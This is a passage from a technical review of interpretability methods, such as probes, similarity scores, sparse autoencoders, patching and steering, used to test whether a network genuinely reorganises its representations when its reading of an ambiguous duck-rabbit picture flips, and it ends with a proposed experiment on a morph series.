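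The hidden layer also changed. After 48 trials, the hidden vectors for the eight bugs lay almost entirely along one line, with the exceptions placed as if they followed the rule. Later the two exceptions moved apart in another direction. This separation was larger when the researchers introduced the exceptions gradually. Networks whose hidden vectors spread over more directions classified the exceptions better (*r* = 0.70).

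However, a network can correct the category of the exceptions without changing its hidden layer. In a control experiment, Rubruck and colleagues froze this layer at its random starting values, so that only the output weights could learn. Introducing the exceptions gradually still improved accuracy on them by about 11 percentage points. In networks whose hidden layer could learn, gradual introduction had helped more after training on a simpler rule, which had squeezed the hidden vectors almost onto a line. Freezing the layer removed this extra benefit.

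This study provides better evidence than Löwe and colleagues' main experiment that networks reorganise, but weaker evidence that they do so abruptly. Its curves are averages over many networks, and the researchers did not test how suddenly individual networks changed.

### Word senses and grammar rules in language models

Language models also learn to separate the meanings of ambiguous words during training. Rivière and Trott (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025) used pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". At each saved training step, they measured the distance between a Pythia model's activations for "lamb" in the two sentences. They then calculated how well such distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

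The match improved sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. The timing was similar in nine versions of the smallest model, Pythia-14M, trained from different random weights. But for most models the researchers used only 20 saved copies, with none between steps 1,000 and 2,000 or between 2,000 and 5,000, so they could not see how quickly the match changed in those gaps. In Pythia-14M, a straight line against the logarithm of the training step explained about 85 per cent of the variation, which is also consistent with a more gradual change.

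Disabling two attention heads that linked "lamb" to the word before it made the match worse in Pythia-14M. In the larger Pythia-410M, disabling six heads had very little effect. These tests show what helps separate the meanings, but not whether the model uses the separation to predict the next word. Measuring how disabling the heads changes the probabilities of words such as "roasted" and "bleated" would test that.

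The theory of two multipliers is less certain to hold for these models. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) notes that similar explanations of sudden learning in transformers rely on simplified attention and extremely small initial weights.

A change of category during training can also be temporary. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models trained on examples that fit two different grammar rules for turning a statement into a question. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Only the second rule turns "The dog that can bark will run" into the correct question, "Will the dog that can bark run?" In 30 training runs, all the models at first moved the first auxiliary in new sentences of this kind. As training continued, many swung widely between right and wrong answers on these sentences, while their performance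 on familiar kinds of sentence stayed stable. An experimenter who compared only two saved copies of a model could mistake one of these swings for a lasting switch.

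## Which tests can separate a genuine reorganisation from a change of answer?

If a model's answer flips from "duck" to "rabbit", the cause could be a threshold crossing, a readout change or a reorganisation, and each would produce a different set of measurements.

| Measurement | Threshold crossing | Readout change | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for "rabbit", read along the control parameter | The score drifts past the midpoint, though late layers may steepen the drift | The score stays level in early layers and changes only in later ones | A probe trained before the flip may fail after it, while a newly trained one works |
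| Distances among many inputs | Unchanged in early layers; late layers may stretch them | Unchanged up to the point where the readout changes | Changed for many inputs at once |
| Layer where runs from either side diverge | Wherever the varied input or context enters; no layer is special to the flip | A later layer, after identical earlier ones | The layer where the new distances appear |
| Patching before and after that layer | Effects in proportion to the evidence moved | No effect before it, a swapped answer after it | No effect before it; after it, the old distances bring back the old answers |
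| Other questions about the same input | Each answer changes at its own point | Only answers that share the altered readout change | Related answers change together |

A readout change and a reorganisation give similar results in the rows on divergence and patching, because both leave the early layers unchanged. But a reorganisation should have wider effects, because it should also affect answers to other questions that use the same representation.

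No single test is enough on its own. The tests, listed roughly by how much a positive result can rule out, are probes, comparisons of distances, sparse autoencoder features, patching, steering and questions about related judgements.

### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe that finds "rabbit" in the activations may have learned the distinction from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. The researchers compared two probes on these labels and on a real task, naming parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model.

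| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good only if we ignore how much the second can memorise. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Someone looking for the layer where "rabbit" becomes readable could therefore pick the wrong one by comparing accuracy alone.

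Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check in November 2026, but it has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that the method suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences. The same is true of pictures. A probe can learn a word's random label because the word recurs in the test data with the same label. Each test picture is new, so no probe could predict its random label better than chance.

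In a morph series, positions recur, so a probe can exploit them. If the model labels the first seven pictures as ducks and the rest as rabbits, a probe that recovers only the position gets every picture right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes use a model's internal state at one point in its written reasoning to predict whether a patch will succeed. Patches from early points succeed more often. One of the paper's control tasks can be solved only by learning the success rate at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

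The equivalent for ducks and rabbits is to use many series in which the model's answer flips at different pictures. Suppose the model calls the eighth picture a duck in 20 series and a rabbit in another 20. A probe that tracks the model's reading must tell these two groups apart, even though all 40 drawings have the same position in their series. Shuffling the labels among the 40 drawings gives the control score.

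### How similarity scores mislead

The next test compares the distances among many inputs before and after the flip. A common score for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Let *X* and *Y* hold the activations for the same pictures on either side of the flip, one row per picture, with each column's average subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

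where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA can miss an important change because the largest components dominate the score. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA depends on the square of each component's variance. If a component with 90 per cent of the variance stays the same and another with 10 per cent changes to an unrelated pattern, CKA is still 0.99. Normalised Bures similarity, a related score without the squaring, falls to 0.90. If later layers use the small component to choose between "duck" and "rabbit", CKA would barely fall when the relevant distances changed completely. The days of the week are close to this case because their calendar ring still accounted for most of the variation after the model's answers had changed.

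The score can also fall when nothing relevant has changed. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few extreme outliers made two perfectly aligned representations look misaligned. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), stretching the distances while keeping their order can bring CKA close to zero. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes researchers who altered representations to reach CKA scores chosen in advance while barely changing the networks' behaviour.

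Soares and colleagues propose measuring the share of comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C" that come out the same way in both sets of activations. Unrelated representations score about one half, however many inputs there are. Outliers have a limited effect because each one appears in only a small share of the comparisons. With 100 pictures, two outliers can move the score by at most 0.06.

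Even a complete regrouping can leave this score above one half. In the invented example of red and blue squares and circles, suppose the four vectors form a rectangle with sides of 1 and 3. Sorting by colour puts objects of the same colour 1 apart and objects of the same shape 3 apart, and sorting by shape swaps these distances. Each object's nearest neighbour changes, but the diagonally opposite object remains the furthest away, so two-thirds of the comparisons keep their order and the score is 0.67.

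An experimenter needs to know how low the score falls without a flip, and can measure this by comparing two paraphrases of the same context. If the score across the flip is no lower than the score between paraphrases, the distances provide no evidence of a reorganisation.

### Missing and misleading features

Sparse autoencoder features can show what has changed as well as how much, for instance if a feature for bills switches off and one for ears switches on. But features can switch while the activations change smoothly, as the garden path sentences illustrated. This may be more common in long contexts, because Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary in more directions as a text gets longer, while standard autoencoders are designed on the assumption that about the same number of features is enough at every position. If context is the control parameter, the features may therefore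 describe the activations less well after a late flip than before it.

The features also leave information out. On web text, three standard autoencoders left 21 to 31 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations unexplained. In stories, their features matched the quickly changing part of the activations better than the slowly changing part (a CKA of 0.54 against about 0.36), but a new reading that persists for many words would belong mostly to the slow part. In the graph-tracing task, the features only partly reproduced the map visible in the activations.

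A direct check is to run the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations. If the flip moves or disappears, whatever the autoencoder left out helped to cause it.

Simple coding errors can make features appear to prefer one reading when they do not. Agate ranked pictures by how strongly each feature responded, to find features that preferred one reading. More than 99 per cent of the values were exactly zero, and a standard sorting function ranked tied values by their order in the file. The file listed one category before the other, so roughly 14,000 features per group of illusions wrongly appeared to prefer one reading. Giving tied values their average rank removed the error. Shuffling the order of the pictures, with their labels attached, would have exposed it. Shuffling only the labels would not have, because the false preferences would have disappeared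 along with any real ones.

### Patching at the switch point

The cleanest comparison for patching uses two runs with the same picture and question but with contexts just on either side of the flip. The two readings are nearly tied there, so a tiny change can swap the answer, and researchers should measure the logit difference instead of counting swaps. They should also be cautious about late layers, where patching the last position almost replaces the answer itself, as it did in the experiment with grids and rings.

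Replacing only part of an activation raises a harder problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies a number *x* through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Only *h*<sub>3</sub> normally carries the number to the output. *h*<sub>1</sub> has no effect on the output, and *h*<sub>2</sub> is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero on every ordinary input. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in part of the run on 5, along the direction that combines *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> equally. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Because this matches the output for 5, the network can appear to store its number along the patched direction, when the patch actually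 changed the output by activating *h*<sub>2</sub>.

The same researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model normally completes with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. Patching along a direction trained this way in a feed-forward layer cut the logit difference in favour of "Mary" by 46.7 per cent. Patching all of that layer's hidden activations instead raised the difference by 8 per cent. Removing the part of the direction that does not affect the layer's output shrank the cut from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent.

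Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that *h*<sub>3</sub>, the unit that really carries the number, also fails the test of removing the part that does not affect the output. The output depends on 2*h*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub>, so changes in which these two terms cancel do not affect it, and the direction of *h*<sub>3</sub> partly overlaps with such changes. Removing the overlap leaves only 20 per cent of the effect, and the output in the example becomes 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases.

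That figure is a poor measure of the effect, since a patch can remove half of a large logit difference without changing which name the model chooses. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of the model contribute to the choice, so one part that reliably shifts it this far is important. The objection to their test is stronger, since losing most of an effect after removing the ignored part does not prove that a direction is misleading.

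Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a more general check that compares a partial patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must shift the answer in the opposite direction. The larger effect does not mean that the part isolates the concept better.

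They measured how large the excess can be. In a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced about 10 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole review. Patching only a direction trained with DAS at the same place produced 86 per cent. Freezing the model's attention patterns removed most of the trained direction's effect, so the patch worked mainly by changing what later positions attended to. Just before the output, a trained direction moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole review did. Across 14 models, this overshoot fell close to zero when the training objective was changed to match the effect of the whole swap, with no reward for exceeding it.

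Comparing the effect of the whole patch with that of the part can miss a misleading direction. In the three-unit network, patching all three units and patching along the misleading direction both change the output from 1 to 5. But the second patch sets *h*<sub>2</sub> to 2, which no ordinary input does. A careful study would therefore report both effects and check whether the patched values occur in ordinary runs.

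### Steering as a test of whether distances matter

Steering adds the same vector *s* to the activations for every picture, which leaves the distances between them unchanged:

$$\lVert (h_i + s) - (h_j + s)\rVert = \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert$$

Steering can help test for a reorganisation because adding the same vector to every picture's activations leaves the distances between them unchanged. Suppose a story changes how a network reads many ambiguous pictures, and their activations move by an average of *s*. If adding *s* without the story changes the answers just as much, the flip does not need any change in the distances at that layer. If adding *s* changes few answers, but patching in each picture's own activations from the run with the story changes many, the differences in how the activations moved must matter.

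The steering vector should be computed from a difference of averages, not trained to change the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, under certain conditions, patching along a difference of averages has about the same effect as patching the whole state, whereas patching along a direction trained for a larger effect exceeds it. Their experiments covered only patching, but training a steering vector to change the answer also rewards a larger effect.

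Steering can also push activations outside their normal range, as Grant and colleagues found for several interventions. Comparing the length of steered activations with that of ordinary ones detects some of these cases. This comparison would have missed the DAS directions, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between two natural states, but it can still activate an unusual pathway.

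In the experiment with grids and rings, Kowalyshyn and colleagues steered ring texts towards the grid at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. This recovered 0.042, 0.087, 0.180 and 0.449 of the difference in preference, almost exactly in proportion to the strength, as one would expect if steering added evidence to a fixed readout. A strength of −5 produced only −0.192, perhaps because the ring texts already favoured the ring. The researchers did not test with steering whether distances between words mattered, so these numbers do not show whether the change was a common shift or a reorganisation.

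### Do related judgements change together?

If a network's reading of the duck-rabbit drawing really changes from duck to rabbit, the bill should become ears and the animal should face the other way. Heat maps colour the pixels that most influenced a classifier's answer, so they cannot show this change when the same pixels form both animals. In *Do you see what I see?*, Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025) made pictures that each blend two animals, such as a penguin and a horse, and tested two popular heat-map methods on them, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. In their examples, the maps for the two animals overlapped heavily, and one map for "bear" highlighted a rabbit's head.

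These examples were selected, so they don't give a failure rate. Heat maps work better when the competing interpretations depend on different parts of the image, as they partly do in the duck-rabbit. But even a perfect map would show only where the evidence was, not whether the model treated a long shape as a bill or an ear.

The animals in the blended pictures differ in where the right eye is and which way they look. Newen and colleagues fine-tuned five image classifiers on pictures with an arrow for the direction of gaze or a mark near the eye. Accuracy rose by more than 20 per cent, while marks in random places did not produce this gain. The result with arrows shows that direction is useful for telling such animals apart, but a classifier may not work out the direction for itself when it chooses an animal.

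Asking the model directly would test that. An experimenter can put three questions about the same picture in separate conversations, so that no answer influences another:

- Is this a duck or a rabbit?
- Are the two long shapes a bill or ears?
- Is the animal facing left or right?

The question about which way the animal faces is the most informative. A model that has settled on the word "rabbit" can answer "ears" from general knowledge, but it can't work out the direction from the word alone. Mirroring half of the pictures prevents the model from learning that ducks face left. The hint "It starts with 'r'" is useful for comparison. If the hint changes the name the model gives but not the direction, it has changed the model's choice of word but not how the model reads the drawing.

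A threshold crossing can also change all three answers, though usually not at the same moment. Suppose the evidence for "rabbit" rises by 0.2 logits with each sentence of a story, and the question about direction has a bias of 0.6 logits towards the duck's direction. Its answer will flip three sentences after the answer to an unbiased question about the name. If an abrupt reorganisation causes the flip, the answers should change at the same sentence despite such biases. Simultaneous changes don't prove a reorganisation, however, because a jump in the evidence at an early layer would also flip every answer at once. The transfer test is best at ruling out a superficial change of word, and showing more than that also requires the tests of distances.

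Research on editing facts in language models shows why related answers are worth checking. Makelov and colleagues note that changing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it. They also show that an edit can work through a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited weights stored the fact. Similarly, if a network changes its answer about an ambiguous picture but not the related answers that should change with it, it may not have reorganised how it categorises the picture.

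Some related measures can disagree for other reasons. In Ding's garden path experiments, errors on follow-up questions hardly correlated with traces of the first reading in later sentences. The experimenter should therefore choose the related questions in advance and confirm that the model answers them correctly for clear examples of ducks and rabbits.

### A complete experiment on a morph series

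Like rotation, morphing alone cannot reveal a reorganisation in an ordinary transformer. The experiment below therefore varies a story placed before the picture, and uses the morph series as a set of many inputs whose distances from one another can change. Because the story comes first, it can affect the activations at the image tokens in a vision-language model, even though the vision encoder does not receive it.

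The materials include 60 series of 15 drawings that go from a clear duck to a clear rabbit, with half of the series mirrored. Another 20 series, also of 15 drawings, go from one clear duck to another or from one clear rabbit to another, for a total of 1,200 pictures. The story has 16 sentences that gradually suggest a rabbit without using the word, for example by mentioning a burrow and a missing carrot. A paraphrase and a neutral story with the same number of tokens serve as comparisons.

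The model receives each picture after 0 to 16 sentences of each story, followed by one of four questions: the three about the duck or rabbit, and one about whether the animal has feathers or fur. This takes about 245,000 short runs, which is feasible for an open model with 7 billion parameters. Because the question comes last, it cannot change the activations at the image tokens, so the experimenter needs to record these only once for each picture and story.

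The experimenter uses 20 of the ambiguous series to choose layers and calculate averages, and the other 40 to produce the results. Because pictures in the same series are not independent, the experimenter resamples whole series to get the margins of error. If the gap between when the name flips and when the direction flips has a standard deviation of 2 sentences across series, 40 series give the average gap to within about 0.6 of a sentence, which is enough to detect a gap of one sentence.

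The first test uses distances between pictures. At each layer, the experimenter averages the image tokens to get one vector per picture, then calculates how many comparisons of the form "picture A is closer to picture B than to picture C" stay the same from one sentence to the next, as a share of the total. In a sudden reorganisation, this share should drop at the sentence where the answers flip, to below the share that stays the same between the story and its paraphrase. Ambiguous drawings from many series should also move nearer to clear rabbits and away from clear ducks.

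The causal test uses the run with the neutral story, where the model still answers "duck". The experimenter replaces the activations at the image tokens in one layer, then lets the rest of the model run. The shift is the average difference between the two stories in the 20 reserved series. The last two columns give invented logit differences in favour of "rabbit".

| Activations at the image tokens | Average position | Distances | If only the shift matters | If only the new distances matter |
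|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral story, unchanged | Old | Old | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Rabbit story | New | New | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Neutral story plus the shift | New | Old | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Rabbit story minus the shift | Old | New | −1.5 | +1.0 |

The second row is the whole-state patch that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend as a reference. This patch changes the logit difference by 2.5. If the change were only 0.2, the story would be acting mostly through the text positions, as verbal hints appear to do, and not through the picture's representation.

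The third row gives the result that would refute a reorganisation. The experimenter might decide in advance that the claim fails if the shift alone produces at least 90 per cent of the whole patch's effect, a logit difference of +0.75 or more. This criterion has to apply at every layer up to the one where the distances change, because a common shift in an early layer can push ambiguous drawings over a fixed boundary and leave clear ones where they are. Late layers will then show new distances even though the network has only crossed a threshold. The claim also fails if the distances change no more across the flip than between paraphrases.

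Several controls guard against other explanations:

- **Unambiguous inputs:** clear ducks should remain ducks after the full story. If they become rabbits, the story is overriding the picture.
- **Random directions:** 100 random vectors with the same length as the shift should have little effect on the answer.
- **Shuffled labels:** so should a shift calculated after randomly swapping the labels "neutral story" and "rabbit story" for each picture.
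- **Held-out consequences:** the experimenter should choose the layer and the shift using only the question about the animal's name. If the same patch then reverses the answer about direction on new drawings, it has changed more than a preference for a word.
- **A second model:** it should have a different vision encoder, unlike the five LLaVA models that Takatsuki and colleagues compared.

A positive result would require the whole patch to change the answers, the shift alone to have little effect, and the new distances to produce most of the effect on both the name and the direction. The reorganisation would be abrupt only if the change in distances were concentrated in the sentence where the answers flipped, and gradual if it were spread over many sentences.
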